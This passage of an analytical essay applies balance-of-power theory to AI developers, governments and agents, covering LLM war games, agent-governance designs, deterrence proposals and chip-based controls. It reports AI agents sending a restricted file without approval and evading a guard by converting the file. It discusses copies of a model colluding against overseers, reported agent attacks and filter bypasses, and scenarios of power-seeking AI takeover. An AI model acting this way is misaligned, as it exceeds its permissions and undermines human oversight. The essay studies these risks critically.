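| Sonnet (Anthropic) | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All four | 65 | 81 | 100 | 43 |

A third player makes war more likely even if no agent becomes more aggressive, because one more agent might attack. But individual agents also attacked more often, about 49 percent of them in the baseline games and 62 percent in the three-player games.

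Most wars began in the first round, including 51 of the 52 in the baseline version. Messages prevented many wars, as they did among the human players in Cason and Mui's experiments. In one game, a GPT-5 agent proposed that each side announce any attack one round in advance, so that neither had to fear a surprise. In 27 of the 34 wars that broke out despite the messages, only one side attacked.

All the agents were equally strong, so the experiment cannot show how they would respond to a stronger rival. Equal strength alone did not prevent conflict when a first strike ended the game. A direct test would vary only the rival's strength, which neither Chupilkin nor Jensen and colleagues did.

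### Why these results are weak evidence for realism

Evidence supports a theory only if it would be less likely if the theory were false. Language models are trained on Thucydides, Waltz and many textbooks and essays about the balance of power. If states seldom balanced, those texts would be the same, and a model trained on them would probably still recommend balancing. Its recommendation is therefore better evidence of what people have written than of what states do.

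The agents in these games may also be reproducing the theory, in which case their behaviour cannot confirm it. When agents knew that there would be ten rounds, 60 of the 80 games ended in war in the first round. A Gemini agent wrote that it would "use backward induction", the textbook method of working out what to do in the last round and then reasoning back to the first. By contrast, when Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker had students play a series of ten-round games with a similar structure in the 1980s, experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end.

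The prompt also told the agents that a successful surprise attack was the best outcome. Developers train models to follow instructions, so an agent may attack because it takes that outcome as its goal. Chupilkin says the results are not direct evidence about how states would behave, and that the agents' written reasoning may not reveal how they reached their decisions.

The experiments are better evidence about the AI systems themselves. One model attacked in 95 percent of games and another in none, which matters if a ministry asks a model whether to resist a neighbour or companies let agents bargain for them. Such results apply to particular models and prompts, so the tests would need repeating whenever either changes.

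### Separated powers for agents

Some researchers want to restrain AI agents with institutions like those Madison designed for officials. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, Ruan (2026) objects that one agent often plans a task, carries it out and judges the result. He proposes three separate branches, one to write the rules for a task, one to do the work and one to check it before anything takes effect. This is a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and its main example is an imagined cross-border payment. The design also relies on a crypto token named after the foundation he works for.

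*AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) develops the idea for agents with different owners. The agents propose, debate and vote on rules, which become programs on a public blockchain, a shared record that no participant can secretly alter. Ordinary software executes the rules. Humans write the basic rules, which agents cannot change, and act as judges. An agent's owner bears the penalty if the agent misbehaves. As in Madison's scheme, members have a selfish reason to behave, because agents put up deposits and lose work if their reputations fall.

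AgentCity is still mainly a proposal. Ruan and Zhang predicted that agents under the full system would complete at least eight of ten project stages, and agents without governance fewer than 40 percent. When they published the design in April 2026, the main experiments were still running. They had completed only small pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts, which showed that the set-up was workable.

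*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared six sets of rules on the same tasks. An agent working for an organisation called Alpha held a restricted file and needed a specialist's help. It could use a specialist inside Alpha or send the file to one at another organisation, Beta. Sending the file to Beta without approval was forbidden but worth 10 points, while sending it with approval was worth 9. The value of staying inside Alpha varied between 10 and 2.

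| Rules | Violations in 384 runs |
|---|---|
| No rule given to the agent | 46 |
| Short written rule | 27 |
| Detailed written rule | 0 |
| Detailed written rule plus the file's original permission | 7 |
| Software guard that checks the file's current label | 22 |
| Software guard that checks the file's original permission | 0 |

Without a rule, the share of runs in which the agent unlawfully sent the file to Beta rose from zero to about 21 percent as the value of the internal route fell. Nobody had told these agents about the restriction, so the result shows that they responded to incentives, but not that they would break a promise. The 27 violations of the short rule are closer to a broken promise.

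No force backed the detailed rule, yet no agent broke it or tried to. For these models and tasks, that counts against the strict version of the claim. However, breaking the rule would have gained the agent only one point more than asking for approval. Even if the runs were independent, zero violations in 384 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.8 percent.

One of the two software guards checked the original permission. Agents attempted a violation in 51 runs with this guard, and it stopped every attempt. In 44 of those runs, the agent then finished the task lawfully. The other guard relied on a label that an agent could change by converting the file into another form. All 22 of its failures happened this way, and one model, DeepSeek V3.2, accounted for 18 of them. Presidents have escaped term limits in a similar way, by having a friendly court reinterpret the rule.

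Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives*, tested whether an institution's guarantees depend on the quality of its members. In their simulated settlement, a central record accepted or refused every action. They disabled parts of the inhabitants' decision-making, erased their memories during tasks, fed them false information, and replaced them with agents run by a language model. The amount of work done changed dramatically, but the record never accepted the same work twice or a false claim that work was complete. The language-model agents made 2,581 claims to have completed a duty, none of them false. Marsden and colleagues caution that they did not test a capable agent trying to get around the institution.

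In both studies, software stood above the agents, much like Hobbes's common power. It could block an action every time, and the agents could not bribe or threaten it. Only one agent in Abdullah X's main experiment made decisions. The results are therefore good evidence that enforcement from above can restrain agents, but they do not show that agents of similar power would restrain one another. The guards also depend on whoever controls the software.

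### Would many AI systems check one another?

The argument for having AI systems check one another follows the logic of the balance of power. If several systems have different goals and similar abilities, each would lose if another gained control of everything. Each would therefore have a reason to watch the others, expose their plots and resist them, and they might notice things that human overseers would miss.

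The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a version of this argument in a draft about very powerful AI systems that seek power. Suppose each new system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. If one system defeats all the others, humanity has a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler, but if many systems survive, about a tenth of them will be friendly. Even unfriendly systems may want human partners in a coalition, as large states sometimes want small ones. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that several such systems would be safer than one.

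The strength of this argument depends on what the friendly systems have to do. If ten systems have independent values and each has a 10 percent chance of being friendly, the chance that at least one is friendly is about 65 percent. That is much better than having a single system if one friendly system is enough to warn people in time. But if it takes three friendly systems to protect humanity from the others, the chance is only about 7 percent, which is worse than with a single system. On these assumptions, having many systems helps more with detecting a danger than with fighting it. A warning is also useful only if people still have the power to act on it.

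The calculation assumes that each system's values are independent of the others', an assumption that shared training would undermine. Developers use overlapping text and similar methods, so a flaw in one system may appear in the rest. If all ten systems shared the same values, the chance that at least one was friendly would fall from 65 percent back to 10 percent. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites research on negotiation in which agents with similar training converged on correlated strategies. It also reports that stronger models can make collective outcomes worse when resources are limited. But Chupilkin's four models behaved very differently from one another, and two of Abdullah X's four models never exploited the weak guard. Systems from different developers may therefore differ enough to catch some of each other's faults.

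Copies of one model pose a harder problem because each can expect the others to reason as it does, which makes it easier for them to cooperate without an agreement. Chupilkin's Sonnet agents never attacked each other in the two-player games of unknown length, even when they could not communicate. That is welcome in a war game, but the same trust could help copies keep a secret from their human supervisors. The messages that prevented war in his games could also help agents coordinate against an overseer. Outside such games, the research organisation METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), examined a July 2026 case in which OpenAI agents worked together to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

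Separating the agents' roles would not prevent this kind of collusion if copies of one model filled every role, just as separated powers restrain less when one party holds every branch. Ruan and Zhang plan to look for groups of agents that vote alike. Their calculation suggests that five agents submitting identical rankings would stand out clearly among 100 that vote independently. But copies might vote alike without colluding, which would cause false alarms. Colluding agents could also be harder to detect if they agreed on a single proposal and voted differently on everything else, a case Ruan and Zhang also plan to test.

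Even if AI systems did balance one another, humans might have little influence. Suppose two systems each hold 49 percent of all power and humans hold 2 percent. Either system could gain a majority by winning human support, so both have a reason to offer humans good terms. Now suppose three systems hold 33, 33 and 32 percent, and humans still hold 2 percent. Any two systems have a majority without the humans, and no single system can reach one with them, so the humans have no bargaining power. Human influence may also shrink over time if the systems no longer need human labour or consent.

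Humans could also suffer from a conflict between the systems, and Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that long wars between AI systems might make a single system the safer option. They also doubt that a balance would form by itself. In their simplest model, the first system defeats the second if it can attack in less time than its head start plus the time the second needs to prepare a defence. If an attack takes 30 days, the head start is 15 days and the defence takes 3, the second system is ready in time. If the head start is 60 days and an attack takes 6, the second system loses before it can begin to defend itself. Because they think attacks may well be quicker than defences, they take the danger of a single winner seriously even if the leader's head start is short.

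## How AI developers and governments have behaved so far

On published tests, the leading AI developers are a few weeks or months ahead of their nearest rivals, which is relevant to Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's fear of a short head start.

### How close the competitors are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for 352 days after its release in March 2023. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 other models took the lead and held it for a median of about seven weeks and at most 98 days.

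These figures make the lead look more contested than it was because they count models, not companies. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and lost it 96 days later to OpenAI's o1, so the company led for 194 days in a row. Some changes at the top were also too small to mean much. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 by 161.29 points to 161.00, with a margin of error of several points on each score.

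Some developers publish the trained model, so anyone with enough computers can run it. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. A company that beat all its direct competitors would therefore soon face many people running systems about as capable as its own were a few months earlier.

The gap between the United States and China is wider. According to Epoch AI, every leading model since 2023 has been American, and Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, seven on average. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored almost the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released six months earlier.

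Other reports make the two countries sound nearly equal by giving the gap as a percentage, which depends on where the scale begins. Caixin Global (2026) reported a gap of 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record. On Epoch AI's index, Qwen3.7-Max was about 5 percent behind GPT-5.5 Pro, but American developers had needed five months to cover that distance.

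The gap in computing power is much larger. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the American advantage at roughly 16 to one. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 percent as much computing power as the American chipmaker Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027.

Chinese developers stay close to American ones with far fewer chips, partly by following them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist who meets less wind by riding behind the leader. They copy methods that American companies have proven and train their models on the output of American models, which is known as *distillation*. Some also smuggle in American chips. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 if they could not follow. In November, *Beijing's AI ambitions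 are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggested that tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the gap to as much as nine months.

On this evidence, no developer or state is dominant. But test scores are an imperfect measure of power because they do not show whether one actor could defeat another. They also mostly cover released models, so a company that keeps its best system for its own use could be further ahead than the index suggests.

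### Promises between companies

Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that pledge, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It kept other parts of the policy, including a requirement to add safeguards as its models become more capable.

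Nobody could punish Anthropic for this change, except employees or customers by leaving. Anthropic had written the rule and could amend it. It did so openly, so "breach" is too strong a word. But others can't rely much on a promise that a company can remove when it becomes inconvenient.

The reason Anthropic gave fits poorly with the balance-of-power argument, which predicts restraint when rivals are close. Anthropic said it could pause only when they were not. Rivals can punish a company for cheating its partners or overcharging its customers, because partners and customers can go elsewhere. But rivals have no reason to punish it for neglecting safety if the neglect mainly endangers third parties, and they gain if it pauses work as a precaution.

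In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that safety work needed time to catch up with what the models could do. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, his two reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their own successors and that OpenAI's agents had carried out attacks that went beyond their assigned task.

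Anthropic's chief executive proposed in an essay that each company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, to check whether it followed its own safety rules. He also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic adopted the evaluator proposal on its own. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk, who runs a third developer, endorsed the essay but said that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

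In the cost version, evaluators raise *p*, the chance of punishment, by making others more likely to learn of a broken commitment. They have little effect on *c*, the size of the punishment, which still depends on a regulator, a court, customers or staff. The two pledges were less than three months old in early December 2026. They will face a hard test when an evaluator reports something that would delay a profitable release.

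Staff may be a stronger source of *c* than they seem. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi quotes Amodei as saying that when people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this. If he is right, competition for a small number of skilled people discourages carelessness without force. But Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and thezvi notes that candidates may name whatever reason they think Anthropic wants to hear.

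Amodei also claims that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. thezvi replies that the company sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts the company, and sometimes does not. He adds that Anthropic pushes others to build ever more powerful systems by competing to build them itself.

Amodei does not treat voluntary pledges as enough. In September he justified them partly by arguing that laws take time to pass. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), published in November, set out principles for legislation before turning to Anthropic's voluntary actions.

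### Pauses that one company can end

OpenAI slowed down several times in 2026 without any agreement with its rivals. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it stopped other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use outside tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this decision to an agent that had bypassed a filter and consulted an outside chatbot, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a new model, according to Reuters.

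These pauses delayed OpenAI's work and probably cost it money, and no rival could have forced them on it, so they count somewhat against the strict version of the claim. But agents that ignore their instructions endanger the company that runs them, so OpenAI had a selfish reason to stop. It also had reason to fear regulators, customers and Hugging Face.

OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It alone decides when that is, so it cannot break its word by resuming early. The August pause lasted two weeks, less than a third of the median time that a model has stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index, so it could not have weakened OpenAI's position much. No leading developer has accepted a six-month pause, which would be nearly four times as long as that median.

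### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), describes a single page of voluntary commitments, which Trump called "self-policing". The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, and accept outside audits and board oversight.

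Unlike states, developers do not live in anarchy, because the American government has authority over the American companies and could enforce an agreement between them, but it chose not to attach a penalty to this one. It could still publicly embarrass a company, refuse it contracts or ask Congress for a law, so *c* is not zero. But a company would have to guess whether Trump wanted to use any of these powers.

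Few of the accord's requirements had taken effect by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials and signatories met on 3 December to set dates. The companies agreed to hire an external auditor and form the internal team by 31 December. They committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, but said only that they would "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same day. The first deadline had not yet passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies had kept the accord.

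Each company will hire its own auditor, and its own board will judge the result. Hobbes would have said such a company is still the judge in its own case. An auditor can still raise *p* if it publishes what it finds, or if its resignation would alarm investors.

### A lead that one side wants to keep

Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, aiming to stay ahead in AI rather than to create a balance of power. Anthropic supports these controls, and argued in its May 2026 paper that closing their loopholes could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028.

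Anthropic's reasoning resembles that of Organski, who thought that rough parity was dangerous and that one side's clear superiority kept the peace. Anthropic argued that a close race would push companies to release models without proper testing and make governments reluctant to regulate them. It also argued that a large American lead would deter aggression, attract more allies and give Washington leverage in safety talks with Beijing. The expectation about allies follows Schweller rather than Waltz, since it assumes that other states will join the strongest side for what it can offer them.

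The paper also contains an argument that weakens its conclusion. Anthropic wrote that authoritarian governments have always depended on human enforcers, and that powerful AI could free them from that dependence. The same would be true of any government with such systems, including an elected one whose leader wanted to stay in office. Anthropic answers that democracies should hold the power because their institutions are better, but it proposes no outside check on the country that would have the lead. Anthropic also competes with Chinese companies to sell models, so it would profit from the controls it recommends.

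An announced plan to lock in a lead also creates the commitment problem in Fearon's model of shifting power. A government that expects to be two years behind in 2028 has a reason to act while the gap is still about seven months, whether by copying models faster, by restricting exports that the United States needs, or by the sabotage that some writers propose as a deterrent. An American promise not to abuse the lead would have to persuade Chinese leaders who could do little if the United States later broke it.

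Anthropic had complained in its paper that American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so Chinese companies could train models in data centres in Southeast Asia. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. The Chinese state media article *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

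### Talks between Washington and Beijing

While it tightened these controls, the American government began to talk with China about AI risks. In September 2026 Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The two governments described the talks differently. According to The Express Tribune, the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement called the talks the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

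The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to China's state news agency Xinhua, in a report carried by Global Times, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep it under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two sides agreed on minimum guardrails. But BigGo Finance is a minor financial site and its report fits poorly with the others, so it is safer to assume that the leaders agreed only to keep talking.

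The trade truce between the US and China is a useful comparison with their safety channel. Both governments hold back measures that would hurt the other, and each could retaliate within days, the US with tariffs and China with restrictions on rare earths. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that an earlier meeting extended the truce to 10 January 2027, although the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved. The truce has lasted because breaking it would be expensive for both. The safety channel has also lasted, but it has not required either government to give up anything it wanted.

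### Rivals as a restraint and as an excuse

Competition has so far prevented any developer from dominating the others, but each also gives its competitors as the reason for not slowing down. Amodei, for example, wrote in an essay that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows, because otherwise Chinese projects will overtake them. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, said that the United States was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts".

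On this reasoning, a larger lead would make it safer to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the fear of China is partly psychological. When tests show that China is behind, people cite its engineers, electricity or data as reasons to worry. Qian thinks none of these matters much for now. Of 100 leading Chinese-born researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and cheap electricity does not make up for a shortage of chips. If she is right, a wider gap would not lead to a slowdown, because the people who fear China would find another reason to hurry.

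ChinaTalk questions whether the United States would lose its lead by slowing down. If Chinese developers did not depend on American ones, a six-month American halt would cut a lead of six and a half months to about two weeks. If half of their progress came from following American developers, the lead would fall to three and a half months. The lead would shrink even less if American companies kept improving their models but delayed releases by six months, because Chinese developers would have nothing new to copy in the meantime. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate its companies without an agreement with China, although it accepts that limits on computing power would reduce the lead.

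This estimate suggests that the competitors are less independent than a balance of power requires. A follower that falls behind whenever the leader stops publishing or selling what it makes cannot easily replace the leader. It can still prevent the leader from becoming dominant, as long as the leader keeps publishing or selling its work.

### Behaviour before anyone is dominant

All of this conduct comes from actors with close rivals. Developers need customers, investors, chips and skilled staff, and governments need each other's exports. Today, a company that would always keep its word has nearly the same reasons to behave well as one that would drop its promises as soon as it safely could.

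Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be principled or merely prudent. A principled developer would have a 95 percent chance of keeping its promise about evaluators through the first year, and a prudent one would have a 90 percent chance, because it still needs its staff and customers. If the developer keeps the promise, the observer should raise the probability that it is principled from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. Many more months of the same behaviour would add little evidence as long as the developer still needs other people.

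The period is also short by historical standards. The AI pledges are only months old, whereas Russia left Ukraine's borders alone for almost twenty years before it took Crimea.

A more informative case would be a developer or state that had gained a long lead and found an old promise burdensome. Anthropic's February policy describes such a situation, since it leaves room for a pause only if the company is well ahead of its competitors. Anthropic would then lose the least by pausing, but its competitors would also be least able to penalize it for continuing.

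## Proposals for keeping AI powers at rough parity

Anthropic's policy allows for the possibility that one company will move well ahead of its competitors. Some writers expect a much larger gap, in which a state or company with advanced AI would have nothing to fear from anyone, and have proposed ways to prevent this gap or make it less dangerous. How much these proposals matter depends partly on whether AI could give anyone a decisive strategic advantage.

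### Could AI end the balance?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is a paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and they argue that a state that alone possessed it could invent weapons faster than its rivals could respond. The state would have what they call *subnuclear dominance* if it could subdue other states with cyberweapons or new drones but still had to fear their nuclear missiles. It would have a *strategic monopoly* if it could also neutralise the missiles, for instance by tracking submarines and mobile launchers.

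A short lead could become a long one if AI systems took over AI research. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an *intelligence recursion* and consider it the most plausible path to dominance. Suppose two developers are three months apart, and each can do research ten times faster once its systems no longer need human researchers. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader has done 30 months' worth of work at the old pace, so the gap in what their systems can do has grown tenfold even though the rival is still three months behind. The speed-up could be much smaller if research has to wait for chips or physical experiments.

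Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that anyone could get a strategic monopoly. Suppose a rival has 300 warheads and the leading state has a 99 percent chance of stopping each one. If the attempts are independent, there is still a 95 percent chance that at least one warhead gets through. To cut that chance to 1 percent, the leader would need a success rate of about 99.997 percent per warhead, and it would need to be sure of this without having tested it against a real opponent. A cyberattack that disabled the rival's whole command system would avoid the problem, because all the missiles would fail together. Patell and Guest think it is not at all clear that a decisive advantage will be possible, and they cite several analysts who stress the many demanding technical conditions it would require.

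But surviving missiles protect less than this arithmetic suggests. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and they cannot believably threaten to use them over a broken trade agreement, just as Russia could not use its missiles to punish the United States for leaving the ABM Treaty. A state with subnuclear dominance could therefore ignore most of its promises without risking destruction.

Slow deployment is another reason to doubt that a short lead in AI would bring military dominance. If AI designed a new interceptor in a week but factories needed three years to build enough of them, a rival seven months behind would have its own design long before the leader had enough interceptors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Part III* of a series on AI chips, suggest that limits on the size of armed forces could preserve a balance if states need to build large fleets of drones to turn better AI into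 military strength. They warn that AI might also help through hacking, persuasion or better strategy, which need no new equipment.

The host of the 80,000 Hours podcast said informed estimates of AI's peak effect on the economy range from 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year to total growth of more than 1,000 percent a year. His guest, Ajeya Cotra, who led AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024, explained that some people expect little change because electricity and computers never pushed growth above its usual 2 percent or so. Others expect AI to build the robots and chip factories that make more AI. Cotra leans towards the faster view. She thinks AI will probably outdo the best experts at any remote work in the early 2030s, and could be directing large numbers of robots within a year or two after that.

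A strategic monopoly therefore looks difficult but possible, and a lesser form of dominance looks more likely. Patell and Guest also point out that a rival may attack because it fears a decisive advantage, even if that advantage would never have arrived.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect any government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to damage the project, and they want to turn this danger into a stable system of deterrence called *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. A state would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt training data or degrade the project's computing, then openly attack cooling systems or power plants. If that failed, it could bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. A government that expected these attacks would see little point in trying for a monopoly on superintelligence.

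The scheme depends on AI projects being easy to find and hard to protect. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and that rivals could sabotage it during construction. They want governments to agree not to fortify their data centres, as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. They also want governments to make clear which acts would provoke which response, build large data centres far from cities, and let inspectors tell dangerous projects from ordinary services. They intend the standoff to last only until states have found a safer way to proceed, not for decades.

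*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects a voluntary halt because "without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged". This is the strict version of the claim that only force restrains a dominant actor. The paper's proposal needs only the weaker claim that a threat of sabotage makes an agreement more likely to last.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, doubts that states could see enough to know when to act. Satellites can find data centres but not better algorithms. Senior American officials said they were surprised in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that had needed much less computing power than American ones. False alarms are also likely if dangerous projects are rare. If one suspicious project in twenty is dangerous, an intelligence service that recognises 90 percent of the dangerous ones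 and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones will be right in only about a third of its alarms. Each government would also know that the other might strike by mistake, which would give it a reason to strike first.

Another objection is that sabotage would delay a project rather than stop it. *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that represents only its author's views, argues that developers can go back to a saved copy. Suppose a project needs twelve months of work and a rival can strike at the end of every quarter. If each strike destroys two months of work, the project still finishes after 30 months. If each strike destroys three, it never finishes. In the war games the author had seen, sabotage slowed both sides down but never halted AI development. A government that believes it is competing for permanent security may accept such delays. To deter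 it, rivals would have to threaten wider attacks, which would make war more likely.

MIRI's essay also argues that the *red line*, the act that would trigger sabotage, is in the wrong place. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at fully automated AI research. By then a state might be only weeks from a decisive advantage, and since companies automate research gradually, no single step would clearly cross the line. Inspections could help, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to get rivals to accept them, and a state cannot make that threat believable without already knowing what its rival is doing.

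Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to act. They don't think deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on essential services with nuclear weapons, without saying exactly how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja blame the risk of escalation on the race to superintelligence, which they say would tempt states to attack each other with or without their proposal. They also argue that threatening sabotage would be useful even if a determined rival continued, because it would slow the project, make it more expensive and reveal the rival's intentions.

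The point about escalation is fair only if governments would sabotage each other anyway. A doctrine that makes sabotage respectable could prompt attacks by governments that would otherwise have hesitated. The point about delay is more modest than the original proposal, which said a state seeking a monopoly must assume rivals would disable its project before it was nearly complete. Hendrycks and Khoja still expect that a state facing such a response would not seek a monopoly. They also concede that countries with weak AI programmes, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if they lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models.

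### Rules built into chips

Sabotage works by damaging a rival's computers. Aarne and Petrie propose that rivals agree beforehand on what those computers will do. Each advanced chip would contain a secure processor that could certify what the chip had computed, or refuse to run a forbidden computation. They suggest seven ways to preserve a balance between states, some of which would not need the new hardware:

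- limit the size of models, the data or the computation used in training
- limit each state's total computing power
- limit how capable a model may be, as measured by tests
- require the leading state to give others access to its best models
- let each group of states veto the others' development, for example by withholding a licence their chips need to run
- move all leading AI development into one international project
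- keep armed forces at roughly their present size

These measures would leave some advantages in place. Under a limit on training, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, and a state with more chips could run more AI systems to look for them. Shared models would not make two states equal if one could run sixteen times as many copies, which is roughly the current American advantage in computing power. The veto comes closest to sabotage deterrence, and Aarne and Petrie compare the two. They do not expect states to use it often. Its purpose is to give a lagging state something to bargain with when it asks the leader to slow down or share its technology.

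Each side must also trust the chips. If neither would accept the other's design, every chip could contain two security processors, one made by each side, and shut down whenever their outputs differed. An international body would watch production and test a random sample. If it tested one chip in a thousand, it would have a 63 percent chance of catching at least one of 1,000 compromised chips, but less than a 10 percent chance if there were only 100. Such testing might deter a large secret training project, which would need thousands of chips, but it would do little to prevent the theft of a finished model, for which one compromised chip may be enough.

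Rules stored in the chips could outlast a change of government. Aarne and Petrie would allow an update only if all or most participating states had signed it, so no state could suddenly remove the rules on its own. A state able to make its own chips could still escape the rules by producing unrestricted ones, but the others would have time to notice and respond.

The leading and lagging states would want different guarantees. A leader would rather keep its advantage and promise not to use it against anyone's nuclear forces or independence, a promise Aarne and Petrie call a *sovereignty guarantee*. Like Fearon's declining state, lagging states will lose bargaining strength as the leader pulls away, so they have reason to insist on a balance now. But Patell and Guest report that the chips may take several years to develop, and by then the leader may have less reason to agree.

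### Parity among companies

A government could also try to keep its AI companies roughly equal. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, the leading company's competitors are three to nine months behind. If research became ten times faster, that lead would equal two and a half to seven and a half years of work at the old pace. The company might then become dangerous without defeating an army, just by running the systems that the army, banks and ministries had come to depend on.

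Governments have more power over companies than over foreign states because they can bind companies by law. A government could limit the leading company's computing power or order it to license its best model to competitors. To do this fairly, it would have to measure the gaps between companies' models, including unreleased ones, almost every month. Forced licensing would also give any dangerous ability the model has to several companies at once. And setting the limits would give the government great power over the whole industry, so parity among companies could leave nobody able to restrain the government.

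Other measures work even if companies are unequal. According to Wilbin's summary of the interview with Cotra, she thinks companies may need to report publicly on how AI is changing their own work, because a small government agency could not interpret the evidence fast enough or create the shared knowledge needed to sound an alarm. Companies resist this to protect their secrets and reputations. In terms of Weingast's game, public reports would help others simultaneously conclude that a company had gone too far.

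Once AI begins to automate research, companies could also switch much of their AI labour from building stronger systems to protective work, such as defending against cyberattacks. Cotra finds some version of this in the published safety plans of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. She warns that checking all of the AI systems' work would slow everything down, while checking too little might give the systems the power to take over. The plan also requires a company to slow down when speed is most valuable, so it is least likely to work when rivals are close behind.

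### Restraint by the leader

If parity fails, rivals have to consider what the leader might promise. Hendrycks and Khoja think no promise would be enough, since an American assurance to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia. Patell and Guest are more hopeful and examine several ways to make such a promise believable.

An American government could not prove its good intentions to a rival by spending money on a *sunk cost*, which it pays whatever it does later. Suppose a restrained government would gain nothing by dominating the rival, an aggressive one would gain 100, and a preventive war started by the rival would cost either government 20. The restrained government would pay up to 20 to avoid the war. The aggressive one would pay up to 120, because avoiding the war would also let it gain the 100. The aggressive government would copy any payment the restrained one was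 willing to make, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

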